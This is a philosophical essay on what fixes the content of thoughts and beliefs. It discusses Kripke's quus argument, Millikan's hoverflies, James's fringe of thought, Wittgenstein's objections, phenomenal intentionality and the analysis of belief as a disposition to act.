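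Another objection is that no two people make all the same inferences. A marine biologist who thinks *that is a whale* is ready to infer that it suckles its young. A child who thinks whales are fish is ready to infer that it has gills. If every inference counts towards content, they are not thinking of the same kind of animal, so they aren't disagreeing when the child says that whales are fish and the biologist says that they aren't. The child also couldn't correct her belief about whales, because learning that whales breathe air would only replace it with a belief about something else.

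The usual reply is that only certain inferences define a thought. This works fairly well for "and" but is doubtful for "if". In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q" has exceptions, and it would be strange to conclude that he didn't know what "if" meant. It is also hard to find any inference that everybody who thinks about whales must accept. Some theorists say instead that contents need only be similar. But the biologist's and the child's inferences are similar only if they lead to some of the same thoughts, and those thoughts must then have the same content for both. Long-arm theories do better here, since the biologist and the child are responding to the same animals.

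### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument against explaining meaning by dispositions. Kripke was presenting Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and did not claim it as his own view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* covers the argument in detail.

Suppose a man has never added any number as large as 57. Somebody now asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic tells him that if he wants to use "+" as he always has, he should answer 5. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers. But perhaps the man has never meant addition by "+". Perhaps he has always meant *quaddition*, or "quus":

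- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer the man has ever given fits both functions. The sceptic admits that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about the man must make it false. Kripke lets the man cite any fact, including facts about his mind, and assumes that the man's memory is perfect. The sceptic is asking what there is to know about what the man meant, not how the man knows it. Kripke adds that the fact must show why 125 is the answer the man *ought* to give.

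The obvious fact to cite is a disposition. Nobody had asked the man for 68 + 57, but he would have said 125 if somebody had, so he meant plus. This is a good reply to the quus hypothesis, because his dispositions distinguish between the two functions even though his past answers don't. In the same way, a fragile glass differs from a tough one even if nobody ever drops either.

Kripke's sceptic therefore changes the rival function. Some numbers are so long that anyone would die before hearing them in full. Let *skaddition* be the function that gives the sum of any two numbers small enough for the man to have a disposition to add them, and 5 for all other pairs. His dispositions are also finite, so they too fit both functions.

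People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose a woman regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. Most people would say that she means addition and keeps getting it wrong. But if she means whatever function fits her answers, she means some other function and her answers are always correct. A theory of this kind therefore rules out error in the cases where people most obviously make errors. Hume's boy with no flat triangles poses the same problem.

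According to Kripke, almost all the objections reduce to the point that a disposition concerns what the man *will* say, while what he meant determines what he *should* say. This objection is less clear than the one about mistakes. Some philosophers, including Anandi Hattiangadi, deny that what someone means determines, by itself, what they should do. If the man meant plus, then 5 is incorrect, but whether he ought to avoid incorrect answers may depend on what he is trying to do. If Hattiangadi is right, a dispositional theory only has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, though the woman who says that 6 + 5 is 10 shows that this is still hard.

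The argument applies to beliefs as well as words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that beliefs have contents just as sentences have meanings, so one can equally ask what makes someone's belief the belief that 68 *plus* 57 is 125. The sceptic starts with the content question, since he asks why the man means plus and not quus. But if nothing settles what anyone means, nobody means anything, and the status question has no answer either.

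Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up looking for the missing fact. He says people may describe someone as meaning plus if, in enough cases, that person's answers agree with theirs. Simon Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are finite too, so they fit skaddition as well as addition. And if whatever seems right to a lone speaker counts as right, the same is true of a whole community.

### Larger brains, hoverflies and grasping a rule

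Defenders of dispositions often appeal to ideal conditions, saying that the man would give the sum of any two numbers if he lived long enough and had a large enough brain. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with a vastly larger brain would do. Such a person might go mad, or start following a rule like quus. The defender could also say that the man would carry out his intention to add the numbers, but that assumes an intention with the content that needs explaining.

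Jerry Fodor thought that Kripke was asking too much, since physicists use the ideal gas law even though nobody knows exactly what would happen if gas molecules took up no space. This is a fair reply to the demand for details, but physicists have independent reasons for treating molecular size as a complication. A theorist who sets aside death, boredom and carelessness needs a reason to treat them as interfering with *addition*, rather than as part of how the man computes some other function.

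The way people add suggests a better reply. To add 68 and 57 on paper, someone adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 and writes 12. Each step depends only on two digits and whatever she has carried. She needs only a few dispositions to take these steps, and she can exercise all of them. Repeated often enough, the same steps give the sum of any two numbers, however long. The steps don't depend on how many columns there are, so it would be odd to say that the procedure stops being addition beyond a certain length.

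Kripke considered a similar answer, in which a man says that by "plus" he meant *count two heaps of marbles together*. The sceptic then asks whether by "count" he meant "quount", which differs from counting for large heaps. That question is a good reply to someone who offers an instruction, because instructions need interpreting. But writing 5 and carrying 1 is something a person does, whether or not she is interpreting an instruction. The finiteness of dispositions is therefore less damaging than Kripke thought. Appealing to her steps doesn't help with mistakes, though, because the woman who says that 6 + 5 is 10 makes her mistake within a single step.

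Following Hume and counting dispositions to *correct* an answer is a more promising way to account for mistakes. If the woman lays out six marbles and then five more, she may count eleven and take back her answer. But an overbearing teacher could also talk her out of a correct answer, and some people never correct themselves. The theorist must say which corrections count without defining them as the ones that bring her closer to the sum.

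Ruth Millikan offered a biological reply in a 1990 paper about hoverflies. A male hoverfly chases a female by turning through an angle that depends on where her image falls on his eye and how it moves. One can invent a rival rule that gives the same turn in every situation the fly's ancestors met and a different turn in others. Millikan argued that the ancestors caught females because they conformed to the real rule, and that the rival rule doesn't explain their success. So a fly that departs from the real rule has made a mistake, even if it is disposed to do so every time.

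Millikan's appeal to function deals with mistakes better than any appeal to ideal conditions, but it is harder to apply to arithmetic. Nobody's ancestors survived because they could add twenty-digit numbers, so the relevant function would have to come from learning, or from some more general ability that evolved. The record of past successes is also finite, and it fits both plus and skaddition. Millikan therefore has to say that plus explains those successes better, which is plausible because plus is the simpler rule. But the content then depends on the past, as it does in her account of the frog.

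Others say that people simply grasp what they mean. Kripke objected that any special feeling or image that accompanies "+" could equally accompany quus. He also considered the view that meaning plus is a basic state that nothing else explains. He granted that this view may be impossible to refute but called it "desperate", because he couldn't see how a state of a finite mind could settle the answer in infinitely many cases. Crispin Wright replied that such states are familiar. A landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses has an intention that covers any number of people and occasions, though he has thought of none of them. Wright is correct about the landowner, but his reply doesn't help to explain such intentions.

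Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, makes a similar complaint about philosophers who trace all content to consciousness. He imagines Karl, who is confident that 68 plus 57 will always make 125. Pautz argues that these philosophers must show how Karl's conscious experience explains this, not just say that it does. His own account combines experience with David Lewis's theory of interpretation.

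### Borrowing content from conscious thoughts

Philosophers who start from consciousness still need dispositions, because people keep most of their beliefs while they are asleep or thinking about something else. The phenomenal intentionality theory holds that content originates in conscious experience, which Kriegel describes in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* as the source from which other things get their content. Supporters call all content acquired this way "derived", so for them a belief can derive its content from other mental states without anyone interpreting it.

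John Searle held that an unconscious state has content only if it could in principle become conscious, a claim he called the connection principle. He argued from the fact that people think of things under particular aspects. A woman can want water without wanting H2O, even though they are the same stuff. When her desire is conscious, it presents the stuff to her as water. When it is unconscious, Searle thought, neither her behaviour nor a description of her neurons settles which of the two she wants. It is still a desire for water because it can produce a conscious desire for water. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) explains, a disposition gets its content from the conscious state it is a disposition to produce.

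The principle answers both the status question and the content question, but only for unconscious states. In Searle's theory, an unconscious state gets its content from the conscious thoughts it is disposed to cause, so those thoughts must already have content. Inferential-role theorists instead hold that dispositions are what give thoughts their content in the first place.

Searle's principle also implies that some states psychologists describe have no content, because nobody can bring them to consciousness. Examples are the early stages of vision and tacit knowledge of grammar. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such states count as mental. Fodor and Lepore say in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish original content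 from the fake kind. That is a little harsh, given what Searle says about aspects. But an inferential-role theorist has another suggestion. Someone who wants H2O is ready to infer that what she wants contains hydrogen, while someone who merely wants water need not be, and this difference remains when both are asleep.

Angela Mendelovici uses dispositions for conscious thoughts as well. In an example she gives with Bourget, someone tells a colleague that mental properties of a certain kind *supervene* on physical ones. The colleague asks what she means by "supervene". After a pause, the speaker explains that one class of properties supervenes on another if any possible worlds that are alike in the second are also alike in the first. When she first spoke, she had only a rough sense of what supervenience is and wasn't thinking about possible worlds. But she was already disposed to accept the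 full definition as what she meant, and would have been even if nobody had asked.

Mendelovici and Bourget call the rough sense the thought's immediate content and the full definition its reflective content. On one version of the view, the thought derives its reflective content from the thinker's disposition to ascribe that content to herself. This resembles Hume's remark about "war" and "conquest", except that the thinker must be ready to accept an explanation of the word, not just to notice its misuse. Consciousness settles the status question by supplying the immediate content, and this readiness matters only to the content question, and only for what the immediate content leaves out.

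Mendelovici and Bourget prefer a stronger version, on which the reflective content isn't genuine intentionality. They define intentionality by pointing to conscious thoughts and visual experiences, and they argue that being disposed to think something differs in kind from thinking it. They acknowledge that much of this depends on the definition. A philosopher who took sleeping people's beliefs as clear examples of intentionality would probably reach the opposite conclusion.

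Kripke's sceptic could question either version. The rough sense that comes with "plus" is hardly precise enough to rule out skaddition. If someone asked the man what he meant, he would no doubt say that the rule applies to *any* two numbers, however large. This rules out skaddition if "any" has its ordinary meaning for him, but the sceptic can ask what gives it that meaning. If the answer is conscious grasp, his readiness to explain himself is no longer what explains his meaning. If the answer is a further readiness, as Hume would say, the sceptic can ask the same question about that readiness.

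Mistakes are also a problem for this account. Suppose the woman would sincerely have given the wrong definition of "supervene". If she means whatever she would say she means, then she wasn't wrong about the word. Mendelovici could reply that the woman's disposition to accept a specialist's correction counts too, but she might also accept a "correction" from a persuasive specialist who is wrong.

### Tom's keys

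Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues against identifying beliefs with dispositions to have conscious thoughts. The theory needs refining before he can test it, because a man who often daydreams about flying home from his office on a dragon is disposed to have that thought but doesn't believe it. So the theory has to be that believing something is being disposed to *judge* it, which means thinking it with conviction when it comes to mind.

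Tom puts his keys in the cupholder of an exercise bike at his university gym. Normally he puts them back in his pocket when he finishes, walks to his office and unlocks the door. Today he forgets them and sets off for the office. Schiller says that Tom believes the keys are in his pocket, since he intends to unlock the door and knows that he needs them for that. But if someone asked whether he had his keys, he would realize at once that he had left them at the gym. So he believes that the keys are in his pocket while being disposed to judge that they are not.

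One could reply that Tom is just acting out of habit, but Schiller answers that his behaviour is too flexible for that. On the way he might decide to use the side door, which needs a key, or to fetch something from his car, if the car key is on the same ring. If Tom had remembered his keys, he would be walking to his office in the same frame of mind, and most people would then say that he believed he had them. Another reply is that Tom really believes the keys are at the gym, but that belief would explain nothing he does, since he is walking away from them.

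Schiller also considers whether the question destroys a disposition that Tom had until then. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if the event that should trigger it removes it first. Schiller replies that in the usual examples something separate from the trigger removes the disposition, while here Tom's considering the matter is both the trigger and what removes it. It isn't obvious why this difference matters. The question "Do you have your keys?" prompts Tom to search his memory, and he remembers the cupholder. If the thought that he had his keys merely crossed his mind while he was planning his route, he might well accept it.

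A defender of the theory could also let more than one kind of conscious thought count toward a belief. Before anyone asks about the keys, Tom is disposed to think that he will go in by the side door and that he will be eating in five minutes, and both thoughts take the keys for granted. So Schiller's case refutes the theory that a belief is a single disposition to judge, but not a theory that counts a range of related thoughts.

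Such a theory would still have to explain what the related thoughts have in common. The thought about the side door isn't about keys, but it is evidence of a belief about keys because someone who plans to use that door and knows it is locked needs a key to get in. Schiller allows that his objection doesn't apply to theories that also count dispositions to act, such as the view of belief as a readiness to act in certain ways. On those theories, the fact that Tom is on his way to a locked office also counts toward what he believes.

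## Trying to recall a forgotten name, and the felt fringe of thought

Tom was ready to remember leaving his keys at the gym, but he couldn't feel that readiness before somebody asked about them. An observer could have discovered it by questioning him. James thought that people do feel many other tendencies to think, and that they often feel where a thought is heading before it gets there. If he was right, the readiness to call up other triangles that Hume described might be part of what it is like to think about triangles.

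In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James compared the stream of thought to the life of a bird, which alternates between flying and perching. The perchings are mostly images and sensations, which people can hold still and examine. The flights are the transitions between them, and James thought psychologists had overlooked these because they are hard to observe. Anyone who stops a transition to look at it finds only the last word or image before the stop.

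### The missing name

James's best example was trying to remember a name. He denied that the mind is simply blank where the name should be. Someone trying to recall a name can tell at once that a friend's wrong suggestion doesn't fit, and trying to recall "Spalding" feels quite unlike trying to recall "Bowles". James considered the objection that neither name is in the mind, so only the effort is there, and it must be the same both times. He replied that we have no words for the difference except the missing names, but that a feeling can exist without having a name. He also distinguished feeling that something is absent from feeling nothing.

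That is a good answer to the claim that the two efforts *must* feel alike, but it doesn't show that the missing names make them feel different. Someone trying to recall Spalding's name is presumably thinking of Spalding, perhaps of his face or the place where they met, and that alone could explain why it doesn't feel like trying to recall Bowles's. James's case would be stronger if people knew something about the missing word itself, and he thought they often did. They may sense its rhythm or, fleetingly, its first vowel or consonant.

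Roger Brown and David McNeill tested this in 1966. They read out the definitions of 49 rare words to 56 students at Harvard and Radcliffe, and asked those who felt that a word was on the tip of their tongue to write down whatever they could about it. One definition described an instrument used to measure the altitude of the sun and stars at sea. Students searching for "sextant" thought of "astrolabe" and "compass", which are close in meaning, but also of "sextet" and "sexton", which only sound similar. Students with a word on the tip of their tongue guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. They also had some idea of how many syllables it had and where the stress fell.

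People know things about a word they can't recall, but it is less clear that they feel them, since a first letter may come to mind only when somebody asks for a guess. Later experiments suggest that the feeling of being close to a word carries less information than James supposed. In 1998 Bennett Schwartz reported that people sometimes have the feeling about questions that have no answer. Anne Cleary and Alexander Claxton found in 2015 that people with a word on the tip of their tongue were more likely to judge that they had earlier seen it in large, clear type, although words shown that way were no more likely to produce the feeling. The participants seem to have treated the feeling as a general sign that the word was easy to notice.

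None of these experiments compared how it feels to search for different names, so James could still be right about Spalding and Bowles. But if the feeling is much the same for every word, the search counts as a search for "sextant" because the student would accept "sextant" and reject "sextet". The student would have this tendency whether or not they felt it.

### The fringe and the brain

James found another example in speaking. Before a man says something, he usually has a definite intention to say it, though hardly any of the words have come to him. As they come, he accepts the ones that fit and rejects the others. James guessed that a good third of mental life consists of such quick glimpses of thoughts not yet put into words. He also believed that the whole thought stays in mind as each word passes. Someone who says "the pack of cards is on the table" is thinking of the whole fact throughout,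 with the cards most prominent near the beginning and the table near the end.

William James explained the fringe of thought by proposing that brain processes take time to start and to fade. When someone reciting the alphabet reaches *d*, the process for *c* is still fading and the process for *e* has already begun. As evidence, he cited slips of the tongue in which a speaker puts a sound from an upcoming word into the current one. He compared these fainter processes to overtones, which make a note sound different on different instruments even though nobody hears them separately. He defined the "fringe" as "the influence of a faint brain-process upon our thought", which makes the thinker dimly aware of relations and objects.

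The definition conflates a process in the brain with an awareness of something. The slips are good evidence of the process, since a speaker could hardly borrow a sound from a word that had not begun to form. But people are often surprised by their slips, and nothing in those cases suggests that they felt the next word coming. James inferred the feeling from the process on the ground that every change in the brain presumably has some effect on consciousness. Few psychologists would now accept that, and without it he needs independent evidence that people feel what their brains are about to do.

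James used the fringe to explain the difference between being acquainted with a thing and knowing about it. Being acquainted with a thing means only having the impression it makes, whereas knowing about it means knowing how it is related to other things, and people are only dimly aware of most of these relations. An example from later in the chapter illustrates the difference, though James used it to make another point. Someone who has heartburn for the first time notices only a new taste in the throat. Once a doctor has said what it is, the patient can connect it with other people's complaints and with last night's dinner, and so knows something about it, even though the taste may be just the same.

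Commentators disagree about how the fringe is related to the flights between one image and the next. Daniel, in *Fringes and Transitive States in William James' Concept of the Stream*, argues that they are different. On this reading, a flight connects a thought with the thoughts that actually come before and after it, while the fringe also includes relations that the thinker may never follow up. That would suit a theory of content, because most thoughts of tigers lead to very few of the things they could lead to. But James didn't keep flights and the fringe separate. In a later chapter of *The Principles of Psychology*, he called the sense of what one means a "transitive" fact of mind and, in the next sentence, assigned it to the fringe.

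### Felt by the thinker or recorded by an observer

James held that people are aware of their tendencies from within, and that feelings of tendency make up a very large part of the stream of thought. He knew that many psychologists would explain his examples differently. On their view, one definite image calls up another so quickly that people later think they felt the second one coming. These psychologists accept that the tendency is real, but they hold that an outside psychologist observes it while the thinker feels only its results.

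A theory of content can use tendencies on either view. If only an observer can record them, a thought can be about tigers because of what it would lead to, however little the thinker notices. The theory then also applies as easily to a sleeper or an insect as to a psychologist examining his own mind. The difficulty is that people seem to know what they are thinking without waiting to see what happens next. The woman on the train does not need to hear herself mention her bicycle to her friend to know that she was thinking of it.

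If she feels her tendencies, she can know at once. The feeling might only be a sign of tendencies that would give her thought its content anyway, just as a driver can feel her car pulling to the left, though it would pull left even if her hands were numb. Or the feeling might be what makes her thought a thought of the bicycle, in which case a creature with all her tendencies and none of her feelings would not be thinking of anything. Only the second possibility would make James's discovery, if it was one, a threat to the theories that explain content by tendencies alone.

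James appears to have held both positions. In the later chapter of *The Principles of Psychology*, on conception, he wrote that a state of mind is about a reality if it merely leads to a later state that acts on the reality or resembles it. He later applied this theory of leading to the tigers. On the next page, he called the sense of what one means "an absolutely positive sort of feeling", which turns a mere noise or picture into something understood. For example, someone who says what a wonderful man Jones is means the word "man" to exclude Napoleon, while someone who says what a wonderful thing Man is means it to include him. The sound and the mental picture may be the same in both cases, but the speaker knows which meaning is intended while saying the word.

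The second passage is also hard to reconcile with his 1885 paper, in which the feeling of fragrance comes to know something without changing. If knowing is a relation to something outside the feeling, inspecting the feeling could not reveal that relation.

The passages would be consistent if the feeling and the leading had different roles. James says that the sense of meaning determines the words and images that come next. So perhaps the fringe steers the thinker towards an object, and the thought is about that object because the fringe steers the thinker there. This would also fill the gap in his comparison of a thought to a stone that fits a distant hole, since the thinker's present fringe could correspond to the stone's shape.

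But thought doesn't seem to need a feeling to steer it. James himself described an exhausted thinker whose sense of what is coming has shrunk almost to the passing word. The "associative machinery" still brings up the next word in an orderly way, until the thinker reaches some kind of conclusion. If the machinery can do that with hardly any fringe, it may also do most of the steering when the fringe is fuller.

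The feeling also cannot determine which object a thought is about. James insisted that people can mean the same thing again and know that they mean it, even though the thing "may change from top to bottom" without their noticing. That is reasonable if he is describing how thinking seems to the thinker. But if a thief had swapped the woman's bicycle for its double, she would feel just as strongly that she meant the same bicycle as before while she was unlocking the wrong one. Something other than the feeling must connect her thought to the stolen bicycle.

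### Nonsense that feels like sense

James supplied some of the best evidence against relying on the fringe. He noticed that a person reading a text aloud for the first time can stress every word correctly, which seems to require some sense of how the sentence will continue. After "no more" the reader expects "than", and after "however" the reader expects "yet" or "nevertheless". James wrote that these expectations are so accurate that someone who could not understand four ideas in a whole book might read it aloud with a beautifully intelligent expression.

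This reader's feelings of tendency are about the coming words. A reader can expect "than" without knowing what the book is comparing with what. So James has to show that people feel a connection with the things their sentences mention, not only that they feel where the sentences are going.

Writers can be in the same position. James quoted from a 784-page book, published under the name Jean Story, in which fluids flow from the "terminal loop of each culminate link" of an organism and rise as "atmospheric fruitage". He thought the whole book was nonsense, but he saw no way to tell what sense of connection the author might have had while writing it. He had no doubt that the more obscure passages of the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel made sense to Hegel, but he asked whether they contained anything more than words from one vocabulary in a familiar arrangement.

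James observed that people tend to take what they hear as sense if the words belong to one vocabulary, the grammar goes as they expect, and each word feels as if it brings them nearer to a conclusion. Often they feel only the absence of a shock, such as the one an audience would get if a philosopher suddenly mentioned a plumber's bill in a lecture. A half-attentive listener will correct "casualty" to "causality" with no idea what the sentence means. James thought the border between sense and nonsense was hard for an observer to draw, and impossible to draw from the thinker's own feelings.

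James also quoted a reporter who wrote that birdsong had made the morning air moist and cool, but this is a weaker example than the one from Jean Story. The reporter's sentence makes a meaningful but silly claim about birds, and readers pass over it because they aren't paying attention. Still, one good example is enough to show that the feeling of sense can occur without the sense, just as people can feel close to a word when there is no word to find.

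Jean Story would have needed more than the feeling. James compared thinking in words to algebra, in which people can calculate for pages without asking what numbers the letters stand for, but must put a number in at the end. In the same way, a thinker must be able to turn the last word into the sensations it stands for, or the thought remains "unrealized and pale". This is the theory of leading again. On that account, Jean Story differs from a competent anatomist because the anatomist's sentences would take a reader to something in a body. James can explain this difference without mentioning how it felt to write the sentences.

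Bruce Mangan, who revived the idea of the fringe for cognitive science in papers of 1993 and 2001, gave it a more modest role. Consciousness can hold very little at once, and Mangan proposed that the fringe gives it a summary of the much larger amount of information the brain processes unconsciously. He thought the most important fringe feeling was "rightness", the sense that what one has in mind fits its context. This helps to explain why finding a name and finishing a proof can feel alike. It also explains how nonsense could feel right, if the brain unconsciously checked only vocabulary and grammar. But because rightness accompanies any thought that fits, it cannot be what makes one thought about tigers and another about tax. On Mangan's account, the unconscious processes that the feeling summarizes must determine what a thought is about.

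### Wittgenstein's objections

Ludwig Wittgenstein read James closely and thought James had gone wrong at the start. He wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that when somebody says a word is on the tip of their tongue, it doesn't matter what is going on in their consciousness. The speaker is telling other people that they have lost a word and hope to find it soon. Wittgenstein took James to be marvelling at an experience in which the word is absent yet somehow there, or something is there that could only grow into that word. He replied that this "is not experience at all". He granted that some characteristic experiences accompany the remark, but he noted that characteristic behaviour does too, and that the speaker very often finds the word. He asked what it would be like if people never found it.

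If the feeling never led to recall, it is hard to see why anyone would describe it as having a word on the tip of the tongue. Schwartz's findings with unanswerable questions are consistent with this. People can sincerely say they nearly have the answer to a question that has none, but they learned to say so in cases where the answer usually came.

Wittgenstein had similar doubts about intentions. Someone interrupted mid-sentence can often say afterwards how it was going to end. But if they try to remember what was in their mind at the time, they find only scraps, as if they had a photograph in which only a hand and part of a hat were visible, yet knew what the whole picture showed. Wittgenstein asked what right they would have, if they did find one definite sensation, to call it the intention, since it might just be a particular tickle that came with every intention they had.

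James would presumably say that an intention differs from a tickle because it makes the speaker accept some words and reject others. This difference is real, but it lies in what the intention does, so the answer defends the feeling's role only by appealing to the tendency to accept or reject words. If a tickle regularly had the same effects, it would have an equally good claim to be an intention.

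Wittgenstein also denied that meaning somebody is an experience. Suppose two people hear a word and both think of the same man. Wittgenstein held that even if God had looked into their minds, he could not have seen whom they were speaking of. Even if both had said the same words to themselves, those words would need a language and a context to be about that man. In another of his examples, two people agree on a code in which "tower" means bank. One tells the other to go to the tower, and the other goes to the bank, although "tower" still feels strange when used this way. The listener can therefore follow the instruction without the feeling of meaning that James described.

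The code example is weaker than it looks, because the listener may have had an ordinary thought of the bank, with whatever feeling goes with such thoughts, and only the word felt odd. The remark about God is harder to answer, because it applies to the thought as well as the word. If two men were exactly alike and each had a friend thinking of him, the friends could have exactly similar experiences and still be thinking of different men.

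Wittgenstein offered an explanation of why James's description is so tempting. A man says "I wonder what time it is" and notices nothing special about how he said it. Then he considers that he might have been quoting the sentence or practising his pronunciation. It now seems to him that he must have meant the words in some particular way, and he imagines an "atmosphere" that surrounded them. James had complained that we lack the vocabulary for such things, and Wittgenstein asked why we don't simply introduce one.

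This is a fair warning about examples such as Jones and Man, where the contrast itself may produce the feeling that James reports. It doesn't show that there is never anything to report, and our lack of words for the feeling proves little, since Wittgenstein pointed out that nobody can describe the smell of coffee. His own account of what makes a thought about someone is rather thin. He points to the circumstances and to what people go on to say and do, but he doesn't say which of these matter, and he would probably have thought it a mistake to look for a general answer.

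### Does thinking have a feel of its own?

Horgan and Tienson (2002) argued that consciously thinking that rabbits have tails has a felt character of its own, and that this character determines the thought's content. They rejected a view common among later twentieth-century philosophers, that the felt character of pains and colours could be explained independently of the content of beliefs, and vice versa. Their claim goes beyond James's account, in which a thought has a felt fringe but might still be about its object because it leads to that object.

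Horgan and Tienson's evidence is mostly a series of comparisons. In one, taken from Galen Strawson, two people hear the same sentence, but only one knows the language. Horgan and Tienson say that their experiences are obviously different. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be a complaint about guests or about going to see them, and it feels different depending on which way one hears it. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" sounds like gibberish until the listener realizes that "dog" is also a verb and that the sentence has the same structure as "cats dogs chase catch mice".

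The usual reply is that these differences are sensory. Somebody who understands a sentence may hear its rhythm differently, or picture a guest who won't leave. Horgan and Tienson answer that people can think without words. Someone cooking or doing carpentry while talking philosophy may reach for a tool in a closed cabinet, with no sentence about the tool in mind. Horgan and Tienson say there is something it is like to think that the tool is just there. Perhaps there is, but the example suits their opponents nearly as well. A theorist who explains thought by action would say that the thought is about the tool because the person is ready to reach into that cabinet and not another.

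Robert Wilson tried their experiment on himself and got a different result. He first thought that George Bush was President and noticed sounds and pictures from a televised speech. Then he doodled, walked round the room, had the same thought again, and noticed nothing. In *Are Phenomenal Theories of Thought Chauvinistic?*, Lennon replies that failing to notice a feeling is different from noticing that there isn't one. Wilson was attending to the pictures and sounds, and may have missed something less obvious that the two thoughts had in common, much as people fail to notice their feet in their shoes.

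That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test. People can at least feel their feet when somebody reminds them. If a careful philosopher can look for the felt character of a thought and miss it entirely, Horgan and Tienson can't expect their readers to settle the matter by introspection. Lennon also argues that Wilson must have known he was having the same thought twice, which is hard to explain if there was nothing it was like to have it.

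People can tell a conscious thought from a sensation, tell one thought from another, and say which thought they are having, all without working it out from evidence. David Pitt argued in 2004, as he summarizes it in *Intentional psychologism* (Pitt 2008), that nobody could do this unless each thought had its own felt character. In the earlier paper, this character determined which proposition the thought expressed. The later paper explores a bolder view, on which the felt character *is* the content, just as a pain is a pain because of how it feels and not because it stands for anything.

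A reply based on Tyler Burge's work considerably weakens Pitt's argument. When the woman thinks "I am thinking that my bicycle is unlocked", in doing so she thinks that her bicycle is unlocked. She can't get the content wrong, because the thought about her thinking contains the thought about the bicycle. This holds whether the content comes from a feeling, from the thought's causes or from what the thought would lead to. Burge's point doesn't explain how she tells a thought from an itch, but she could do that if thoughts merely felt different from itches, and it wouldn't follow that the feeling determines what each thought is about.

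The rabbit example has a similar weakness. W. V. Quine argued that nothing settles whether a speaker's word refers to rabbits or to collections of undetached rabbit parts. Horgan and Tienson reply that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about such collections. No doubt it does, since the first is an ordinary thought and the second takes some effort. But Quine was asking about the ordinary thought, and this difference doesn't settle what makes that thought about whole rabbits. Kripke's sceptic could raise the same question about the feeling of meaning plus.

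To show that felt character is enough for content, Horgan and Tienson ask the reader to imagine a creature whose experiences have always been exactly like hers, perhaps a brain in a vat that has never seen a wall. When the reader thinks that the picture behind her is crooked, they say, the creature surely also thinks that there is a crooked picture behind it, though it is wrong. They accept that the two thoughts may be about different individuals, just as two men who look at different barns and think "that's an old barn" are each right or wrong about their own barn. But each man's thought is true only if there is a barn in front of him and it is old, and Horgan and Tienson hold that felt character alone determines that condition.

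This is the most persuasive part of their case, because it is hard to believe that the creature is thinking about nothing. But the creature shares more than feelings with the reader. It expects to see the picture if it turns round, and would be surprised to see a bare wall. It would make the same checks as the reader, or seem to itself to make them. A theorist who explains content by tendencies to think further can therefore agree that the creature thinks of a crooked picture, and only one who requires real interaction with walls and pictures has to deny it.

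A better test would keep the felt character and change the tendencies. Lennon describes someone who has the felt character that normally goes with thinking that it isn't raining, yet says that it is raining and reaches for an umbrella. Lennon thinks that this person is plainly irrational, because she acts against what she thinks, and that a theory on which tendencies fix content can't explain this. But the description assumes that the felt character means *it isn't raining* even in her, which is what the two sides disagree about. If she expects to get wet, is surprised by a dry pavement and has no sense of conflict, it is at least as natural to say that she thinks it is raining and that the thought feels unusual to her.

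Horgan and Tienson write that a particular feeling fixes a particular thought, provided the creature has a rich enough network of "actual and possible" states. They add that someone who believes there is a crooked picture behind her in some sense understands that she could turn round and check, even if this isn't explicitly part of the feeling. A creature's possible states include the thoughts it would have if it looked behind itself or if somebody corrected it. So even on their view, a single feeling in a creature with no tendency to think anything further might not be a thought about a picture.

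## The belief that there is beer in the fridge, as a disposition to act

Joe put some beer in his fridge last night, and he believes it is still there. He keeps this belief while he sleeps and through a long meeting in which he never thinks about beer. A belief like this is a standing state, which a person keeps for hours or years. Joe has no feelings about beer while he is asleep, so his belief doesn't fit Hume's view that believing something is conceiving it with a special feeling. Even asleep, though, he is disposed to do certain things in certain circumstances, such as going to the fridge if he wakes up wanting a beer.

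The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite based an analysis of belief on this idea in a 1932–33 paper. According to Braithwaite, someone believes a proposition if he entertains it and is disposed to act as if it were true. Hacker explains in *Of the Ontology of Belief* that by entertaining a proposition Braithwaite meant only understanding the sentence that expresses it. A visitor who wonders whether Joe has any beer entertains the same proposition as Joe, but only Joe is ready to act on it.

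*Belief as a Disposition to Act* (Engel 2005) traces this analysis to the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, heard Bain's definition in a discussion club and later called pragmatism "scarce more than a corollary" of it. But Peirce did not count every habit as a belief. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first probably won't think about which leg goes first when he imagines getting dressed. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines one breaking out beside him, he will also imagine jumping back. Engel adds that by the "effects" of a belief Peirce meant other beliefs and conceptions, not behaviour. Although James used the example of sailing to India, he apparently never adopted Bain's definition and tied belief to emotion instead.

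### What "as if" means

H. H. Price examined the analysis in his Gifford Lectures on *The Dispositional Analysis*. He agreed that a believer must have entertained the proposition at some time. For centuries many people ate as if vitamins were good for them, but nobody believed they were until people had the concept of a vitamin. He found the words "as if" more problematic.

If "Joe acts as if there were beer in the fridge" means that he acts like someone who believes it, the analysis is circular. Perhaps it means that his actions would suit the facts if there were beer. But most beliefs make no difference to what people are doing at a given moment. Price believed during his lecture that Vladivostok was a large town, but he would have given the same lecture if it had been a village. So the theorist has to focus on occasions when the proposition matters to what someone is doing. Price then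 imagined a man who believes that toadstools are poisonous but eats one for breakfast because he takes it for a mushroom. The proposition mattered greatly to what he was doing, and he acted as if it were false. To exclude this case, the theorist has to say that the man must *believe* the proposition is relevant, which brings belief back into the analysis.

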